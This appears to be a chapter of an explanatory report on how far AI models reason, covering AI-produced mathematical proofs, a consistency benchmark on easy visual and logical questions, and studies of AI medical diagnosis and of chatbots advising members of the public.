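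A much larger release followed on 6 October, with papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In one paper, the model proved that no algorithm can determine, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that this was true for whole-number solutions. They could not extend the result because nobody had found a suitable way to define whole numbers in terms of fractions, and the model's proof avoided that step.

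On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the full proof as an archive of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

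Lists of individual successes can mislead, since companies choose what to announce. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also counts 95 of the top 300 as resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI or by people working with it, in a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

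djbinder found no support for the idea that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes reach by searching through many cases. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure of 21% for OpenAI's October release.

Contamination can't explain these results, because the training data did not contain a solution to copy. This claim is safest for famous problems, because specialists would have known of an existing solution. An obscure problem may have an old solution that went unnoticed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems were relabeled from open to solved on an online list between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier.

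The answer format can't explain them either, because there are no options to choose from. A model could guess whether a conjecture is true and be right half the time, but it would still need a proof. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails, so a model can't get credit for faulty reasoning the way it can on MMLU.

The models learned their methods from published mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that had almost nothing else in common. Human mathematicians also rely on known techniques, so the models' use of them is no reason to deny that the models reasoned. Recognising that a technique applies to an unfamiliar problem is a large part of mathematical reasoning.

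### Why new proofs don't show equal ability everywhere

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often it does. OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results in the October release amount to a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. Three of the proofs were later withdrawn and 14 needed repairs. The low rate is no criticism of the model, since the problems were extremely hard, but a list of its successes leaves out about 3,600 failures.

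Occasional success is also unusually useful in mathematics. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. A researcher can run all 500, have a computer check them, and publish the one that works. The chance that the model solves the same problem four times in a row is only one in 100 million. A person who asks once and cannot check the answer depends on how often the model is right.

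The same company's models can also be strong at one kind of work and weak at a related one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines where its coding agents speed up AI research and where their performance is uneven. Citing it, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Most people would not consider these coding tasks harder than proving theorems.

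### What a model can do once and what it does every time

Humanity's First Exam measures this difference on easy questions. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. Its makers, from Google, wrote questions about tasks such as counting objects in a picture, sorting a list or following the direction of an arrow. They also wrote close variants of each question, with changed names, a different order of sentences or a slightly different picture. The test has 136 families of four questions, and each model answered every question six times.

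Kelly and colleagues estimate the chance that a model is right on a single try, and the chance that it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. They also calculate the chance that at least one of the 16 would be right, which measures what the model can do at best. The table shows the five most consistent models and Anthropic's best.

| Model | At least one of 16 right | Single try | All 16 right |
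|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 100% | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon are about two points apart on the first measure and 12 on the second.

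A single wrong answer can remove most of a family's score. Suppose a model answers each of a family's four questions six times and gets only one answer wrong, on the fourth question. It has answered 23 out of 24 correctly, or 95.8%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only five of them avoid the wrong one. The chance that all four chosen answers are right is therefore 5/15, and the whole family scores 33%.

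If mistakes were random, consistency would be even lower than the table shows. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time, so it would get 16 answers in a row right only 49% of the time (0.956¹⁶). Its actual figure of 80.5% is much higher because its mistakes are concentrated in certain questions, and most families contain none. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering the same question correctly four times. If failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would get all of them right about 77% of the time (0.938⁴), which is close to the actual figure. Failing one question is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail its close variants.

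Kelly and colleagues used another model to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph may still reason correctly from the wrong number. Text-only tests such as MMLU would not reveal these visual errors.

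The makers kept a question only if at least one of their screening models got it wrong, so the test concentrates on known weak spots and its scores are not error rates for everyday use. Nearly all the models in the final comparison came out after the questions were finished, so the makers did not select questions to defeat those particular models. Other tests have produced similar findings. Kelly and colleagues cite research on AI agents in which consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy.

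### Whether failing an easy question refutes reasoning

People also get some of these questions wrong. Four people answered the original question in each family, without calculators or other aids, and were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is inflated because the makers had discarded any question that fewer than three of the four could answer. Across all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

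Nobody measured whether people could answer every variant correctly. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would answer all four questions in a family correctly about 68% of the time. Few would conclude that the person can't reason. Similarly, a model that gets an easy question wrong doesn't always reason correctly, but it may still be able to reason.

The pattern of a model's failures is more informative than any single failure. A model that fails every version of a question on every attempt probably lacks the ability to answer it. In Humanity's First Exam, however, the better models correctly answered at least one version of nearly every question. A model that usually succeeds but occasionally slips has the ability but applies it unreliably. On average, such slips accounted for about half of the lost consistency.

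The other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, often while answering the close variants correctly. These failures are the best evidence for sceptics in this test, because they suggest that the particular wording or picture determined the answer, rather than the underlying problem. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models gave wrong answers to one variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions produced 11 between them. People also share blind spots, such as optical illusions, so even a repeatable failure shows a gap in an ability rather than its absence.

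People and models differ in where they fail. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. People did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest areas. Across types of question, the accuracy of people and models was negatively correlated, at −0.64. An examiner can assume that a person who proves a hard theorem can also count the mugs on a table, but can't safely assume this of a model.

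## What the studies reporting superhuman diagnosis measured

Licensing exams provided some of the first evidence that language models might be able to diagnose patients. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3.5 and other models on three medical benchmarks, including questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. They had an expert read the chains of thought and concluded that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, could often recall the right medical knowledge and reason with it.

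Newer models get nearly all medical licensing questions right. In the MedQA experiment described earlier, o3-mini scored 95.6% on the unaltered questions. But a licensing question sums up the patient in a paragraph and lists the possible answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this format can hide bad habits, such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately. Researchers have therefore moved on to longer cases without answer options. Two studies of this kind appeared in *Science* in 2026. One tested OpenAI's o1 models, and the other tested MAI-DxO, a system from Microsoft.

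### Six experiments with o1

The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reported six experiments. The journal version appeared in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Five of the experiments tested o1-preview on vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients prepared for teaching or testing. The sixth tested the finished o1 on real records from an emergency department. The physicians' scores on the vignettes came from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

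| Experiment | Cases | Model | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal case conferences | 143 | Right diagnosis listed in 78.3% | Lower on 101 shared cases | Model ahead |
| Written reasoning in teaching cases | 20 | 78 of 80 answers perfect | 28 of 80 perfect | Significant |
| Dangerous diagnoses in the same teaching cases | 18 | Median of 92% listed | Similar | Not significant |
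| Decisions about treatment | 5 | Median 89% | Median 34% | Significant |
| Unpublished diagnostic cases | 6 | Median 97% | Median 74% | Not significant |
| Estimates of probability | 5 | Usually closer | Usually further off | Mostly in the model's favour |
| Emergency patients at triage | 76 | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% | Significant at two of three stages |

The case conferences are difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes with an expert discussion. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. o1-preview read each case and produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Two attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) scored each list from 0 to 5, giving a 5 if it contained the exact diagnosis. They agreed on 84% of the cases, then discussed the rest.

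The right diagnosis was on o1-preview's list in 78.3% of the cases and ranked first in 52%. On 70 cases also used to test GPT-4, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4. The graders judged that o1-preview chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 cases and an unhelpful one in 1.5%.

The 20 teaching cases reveal a patient's details in four steps. At each step, two doctors graded the model's written reasoning on a ten-point scale designed to assess how well clinicians document their thinking. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents, who are still in specialist training. The scale rewards a complete write-up, which a model can produce very easily, so the gap may reflect differences in documentation more than in judgement.

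A second measure on the same cases was the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those most dangerous to overlook, that appeared on the first list. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. Listing these diagnoses may matter more to a patient than a well-written note.

o1-preview's largest lead was in treatment decisions. The five cases came with a scoring guide that 25 experts had helped to develop, and 46 doctors using ordinary resources such as internet search had already tried them. The model scored an estimated 48 percentage points higher than these doctors, with a 95% confidence interval of 38 to 59 points. That is a very large difference, but nobody can tell from five cases how far it extends to other treatment decisions.

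The six diagnostic cases came from a 1994 study of computer diagnosis. Later studies that used them have never released them, to keep them out of training data. o1-preview's estimated lead over doctors with ordinary resources was 20.2 points (confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9, *P* = 0.055). The model probably did better, but with only six cases the difference was not quite statistically significant. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on the same cases, which left little room for improvement.

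For the probability questions, 553 doctors and other practitioners had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The preprint gives 12 such estimates for four diseases, and o1-preview had a smaller average error than the practitioners on 11 of them. Overall, o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4.

In the preprint's abstract, Brodeur and colleagues wrote that the model showed "superhuman" abilities in all the experiments. In the *Science* version, they dropped the word from the title and abstract and wrote instead that the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all the experiments. That claim is still too strong for the results on the cannot-miss diagnoses and the six unpublished cases. They do mention in the journal version's limitations that o1-preview showed no robust gain over earlier models on either.

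### Second opinions on emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the closest of the six to real practice. Brodeur and colleagues drew a random sample of patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had admitted from its emergency room over two weeks. o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the records as they stood at three points in each patient's care and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other attending physicians, who had worked out the final diagnosis from the complete record, graded the lists without being told who had written them. When asked to guess, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

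Brodeur and colleagues counted a list as successful if it contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead over the first physician was nine of the 76 patients at triage and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not the third. The grading adds some uncertainty, because the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

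Nobody had tidied up these records for teaching, which answers a common complaint about vignettes, but they included notes from the clinicians who had seen the patient. Even the triage record contained a nurse's notes and presumptive diagnosis. The second-stage record added the emergency doctor's reasoning, and the third added the admitting team's assessment and plan. The experiment therefore tested how well o1 interprets what clinicians have already noticed and written down.

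The news site Semafor reported the result under the headline *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The doctors in the comparison were internists who, like o1, gave a second opinion from the records, not emergency physicians treating patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro praises the study but notes that it did not involve real-time decisions or managing patients. Wei Xing calls the gap at triage genuine but says the study does not analyze which patients the model gets wrong. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those with unusual symptoms.

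Brodeur and colleagues describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept and call for trials in real care. They acknowledge that emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient.

### Whether o1 had seen the cases before

o1-preview's main training data ended in October 2023, so it could have included many of the journal cases. Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before and after that date and found 79.8% and 73.5%, a difference that was not significant (*P* = 0.59).

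A high *P* value does not show that memorisation had no effect, especially in a small sample. The percentages correspond to 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.798 × 0.202/109 + 0.735 × 0.265/34), or about 8.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly −10 to +23 points. If memorisation had raised the model's accuracy on the older cases by 15 points, a comparison of this size would have failed to detect it more than half the time.

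Memorisation is still unlikely to explain most of the performance. The 73.5% on newer cases is high by itself, although with 34 cases the true figure could be from about 59% to 88%. The emergency records were also private. The comparison doesn't establish how much the full set of 143 cases overstates the model's accuracy.

### How MAI-DxO works through a case

In the o1 study, the model received findings that other people had collected. A doctor usually has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, so Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to include those decisions. They converted 304 of the *New England Journal*'s case conferences, published from 2017 to 2025, into interactive exercises.

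Each exercise starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One exercise describes a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils had not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The person or AI system being evaluated can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to one final diagnosis.

A language model called the Gatekeeper stands in for the patient and the laboratory. It has the whole case file but reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the request differed from what the real doctors had done. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly inappropriate but found none that leaked the diagnosis.

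Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the Judge on five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

SDBench also adds up what the investigation would cost. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 price list. If costs weren't counted, a system could raise its accuracy by ordering every scan available.

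MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
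- **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper tests that would be as informative and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel debates and then asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, used without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser, which the patient admitted drinking. It confirmed the diagnosis at a cost of $795.

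The 2026 study has a similar example, which the Chinese outlet 字母榜 describes in *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). A patient with weak legs kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders, while the panel connected the patient's bleeding gums with stomach surgery and a diet low in fruit, and tested for scurvy. The researchers picked these cases to show how the panel can help, so the cases don't show how often it does.

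### How much the panel adds to the model

The comparison group in the preprint was 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, who used the same interface as the AI systems. They averaged 19.9% on the 56 most recent cases, and the best scored 41%.

| System | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
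| o3 with the panel, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI figures cover all 304 cases. Using the full set probably didn't favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on the 56 recent cases. Most of those 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap.

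The standard panel beat the physicians by 62.0 points, and o3 alone beat them by 58.7. The panel's extra 3.3 points were not statistically significant, and the gain became significant only when several panels were combined. The panel did clearly cut the cost of testing for o3. It raised accuracy more for weaker models, and the average gain across the models tested was 11 points.

The journal version from October 2026 also used newer models. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was 83% accurate on the *New England Journal* cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Physicians without those materials scored 22%, according to the Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

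*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best inside the panel and that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from the underlying models. The physician Yesil (2026) also writes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that the models "do the heavy lifting". This makes the result more interesting as evidence on whether AI models can reason, because an ordinary model with a short prompt could already decide what to ask, interpret the answers and usually reach the right diagnosis.

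### Which doctors the systems beat

All 21 physicians in Microsoft's preprint were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. The journal's cases come from across medicine and are difficult even by hospital standards. A patient with one of these diseases would normally see a specialist or a team of specialists, but neither study of MAI-DxO included specialists.

Nori and colleagues reply that nobody could master the full range of these cases. In a complicated cancer case, a primary care doctor's job is to form a first idea and refer the patient to an oncologist. They ask whether an AI system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team, and suggest that such a system could be most useful where specialists are scarce. This is a good reason to value the breadth of the system's knowledge. But their argument also implies that the study can't show whether MAI-DxO is better than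 the doctors who would eventually make these diagnoses.

In the preprint, the physicians could not use search engines, medical websites or AI, because the original cases are online and the physicians might have found the answers. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic. The journal version added the group with reference materials, which scored 36%, 14 points more than the group without them. The ban therefore accounts for about a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and the unaided physicians, leaving 47 points. On the more typical emergency cases, the gap was 33 points.

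The physicians also spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but the researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible. Physicians who expected to treat the patient might have thought for longer or asked a colleague.

### Long lists, clean text and findable answers

Scoring a list by whether it contains the right answer favours long lists. In one of the journal cases, the patient was infected with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularemia second and the right infection third out of seven, and received the maximum score. Doctors do write such lists, so the measure has some value, but each wrong entry may lead to another test, and the scale doesn't deduct points for it. If only the first diagnosis counts, o1-preview's accuracy on the journal cases falls from 78.3% to 52%.

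This objection has less force elsewhere. Brodeur and colleagues limited everyone to five diagnoses in the emergency experiment, and SDBench accepts only one.

The text in these tests is also unusually clean, because clinicians have already selected the findings in a published case and described them in the right terms. Brodeur and colleagues accept that benchmarks of this kind may overstate how well a model would do with messy data, and that their study leaves out what a doctor sees and hears, such as how distressed a patient is. In SDBench the system has to ask for each finding, which removes some of this help. But the Gatekeeper still answers in clinical language, whereas a real patient may misunderstand the question or forget when the pain started.

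Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) was tested in a format closer to a conversation. Actors playing patients had typed consultations, some with AMIE and some with primary care doctors. Nori and colleagues note that this work also assessed qualities such as empathy, which SDBench does not measure. The format may have favoured AMIE, because language models normally communicate by text and doctors usually don't see patients that way. In a separate test, AMIE's developers used the journal's case conferences much as Brodeur and colleagues did, with each case summarised in one prompt and up to ten diagnoses in the answer.

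Finally, every case had an answer to find. The journal chooses instructive cases that end in a diagnosis, and none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The emergency patients in Boston had all been ill enough to be admitted. Always suspecting a serious disease would not lower a system's score on such cases. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the gains carry over to everyday conditions. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, 박 reports.

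### Why accuracy on sick patients is not enough

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people. A diagnostic system detects 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). Out of 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and the system detects 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 people. Only 90 of the 5,085 positive results, about 1.8%, are correct.

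In general, if *p* is the share of people with the disease, the share of positive results that are true is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If half the people tested had the disease, about 95% of the same system's positive results would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 had it, the system would need a specificity of about 99.9% for even half of its positive results to be correct. The 304 journal cases can't show whether any system comes near that specificity, because they include nobody without a disease.

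Doctors often get this kind of problem wrong. One probability question in the o1 study concerned breast cancer, where the true chance of disease after a positive test was 3% to 9%. The practitioners' median answer was 50%, while o1-preview's was 2.8%, just under the correct range. But o1-preview did worse than the practitioners on a question about urinary tract infection, where the true chance after a positive test was at most 8.3%. Its median answer was 90% and theirs was 80%, so it evidently doesn't apply the principle reliably.

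### Two tests with less flattering results

Rao and colleagues published a less favourable study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 published cases, revealing each case in stages from the patient's age and symptoms to laboratory results. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a news release from the researchers' institution, Mass General Brigham, reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information. But every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. Rao concludes that models struggle at the start of a case, which is open-ended and offers little information.

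Differences in scoring probably explain much of why this result seems to contradict the emergency experiment, in which o1 did well at triage. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the list contained the eventual diagnosis, while Rao and colleagues judged whether the whole list was appropriate. A list can include the right disease but leave out others that a careful doctor would want to rule out.

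The study's failure rate of over 80% probably counts partly correct lists of possible diagnoses as failures, judging by its overall score. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes that score as the area of a polygon whose corners are a model's results in five areas of clinical reasoning. If the corners are evenly spaced and a perfect model scores 100%, the area is (*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₂*s*₃ + *s*₃*s*₄ + *s*₄*s*₅ + *s*₅*s*₁)/5. A model with 20% in one area and 100% in the other four would get 68%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78%, so their lists must have earned more than 20% in this calculation. The failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors would fail by the same rule.

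Script concordance tests are another way to examine how people handle uncertainty. The test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis, then a new fact, and rates how the fact changes the likelihood of that diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Experts answer the same questions, and the test-taker's score on each question depends on how many experts chose the same rating as the test-taker. If six of ten experts choose +1 and three choose +2, an answer of +1 gets a full mark and +2 gets half.

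In 2025, Liam McCoy, who also worked on the o1 study, and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that language models performed about as well as medical students on such tests, but worse than senior residents and attending physicians. The models tended to be overconfident, choosing extreme ratings where the experts saw only a small change. On this evidence, models that excel at naming a disease from a full case may be worse than experienced doctors at judging how much one new finding should count.

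Script concordance tests also have a weakness, because their scoring treats the experts' majority view as correct. When practitioners estimated a 50% chance of breast cancer and the true figure was below 10%, a model that agreed with them would have been wrong. A low score can therefore mean that a model weighs evidence badly, or that it weighs evidence differently from doctors who share an error.

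## Whether the models help members of the public who consult them

In most of the diagnostic studies, the model received findings that clinicians had already collected, but people who consult a chatbot at home have to decide themselves which symptoms to mention. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

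### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help people make that decision. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and a team at Oxford recruited 1,298 UK adults in 2024. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five options for seeking care was best, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios were new, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

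The team randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the internet) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose where to seek care and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

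The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition named by the participant | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right place of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
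| Right place of care, participant | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's would be. The groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing at random, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

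Bean and colleagues write on their institute's website that people are "better off" using online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care, which probably matters more for a patient's safety.

The drop from the models' average of 94.9% when working alone to under 34.5% may also overstate the loss. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model that lists more has more chances of a match, and the scoring did not penalise wrong answers. For the choice of care, which allowed only one answer, the drop was much smaller, from an average of 56.3% to under 44.2%, and it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

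### Where the information was lost

The three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69% of conversations. About 26 percentage points of the drop therefore came from conversations in which the model mentioned no relevant condition, and at least 34 came from those in which it did but the participant left the condition out of their answer.

To investigate the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a *New York Times* report reprinted in The Star.

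The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model based its answer on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In two other conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. One model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a participant in the UK.

Two people described the brain-bleed scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency department. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly. That detail is medically important, so it could reasonably change the advice. But the first person had already described worrying symptoms, and the model could have asked how the headache started.

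The second loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to trust the chatbot because they saw it as human-like, and one of them remarked on how confident it seemed. Some participants handled errors well, including a Llama 3 user who noticed that the model had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right answer.

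### Exam scores and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, the benchmark based on medical exams. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's score on those questions with how often its users answered correctly. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

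The exam scores also barely correlated with people's results across scenarios, but that finding is less certain because only six questions concerned tinnitus and only ten concerned bleeding around the brain. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of 16 percentage points, which could easily hide a real relationship. The study also included only three models, too few to establish whether models with higher exam scores generally help their users more.

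Other researchers had proposed replacing human participants with a language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right place of care 57.3% of the time, doing better than the human participants on both measures. Their choices were also unrealistically uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

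When simulated patients' results for choosing care differed by ten points between two scenarios, people's results differed by only two to three points, rather than the ten that perfect prediction would give. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated results and people's results.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) suggests a reason. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same non-medical tasks, and the simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. People in the Oxford study often gave too little information at the start. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients less helpful by adding communication problems, and one medical model's score fell from 78.4 to 62.8. Human evaluators gave these patients an average realism rating of 4.05 out of 5, but patients who seem realistic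 may still be a poor guide to how real users will do.

### Newer models and tools that ask questions

The participants were acting out written scenarios. Ethan Goh, who studies medical AI at Stanford, told the *Times* that people may talk to chatbots differently about their own health. Someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The participants also had the whole case in front of them, whereas real patients may not have noticed some of their symptoms.

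The choice of models is a more obvious limitation. None of the three was a reasoning model, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o that the team tested. The Star reports that OpenAI told the *Times* its current models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce the first loss if they are the right ones, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show whether users make better decisions.

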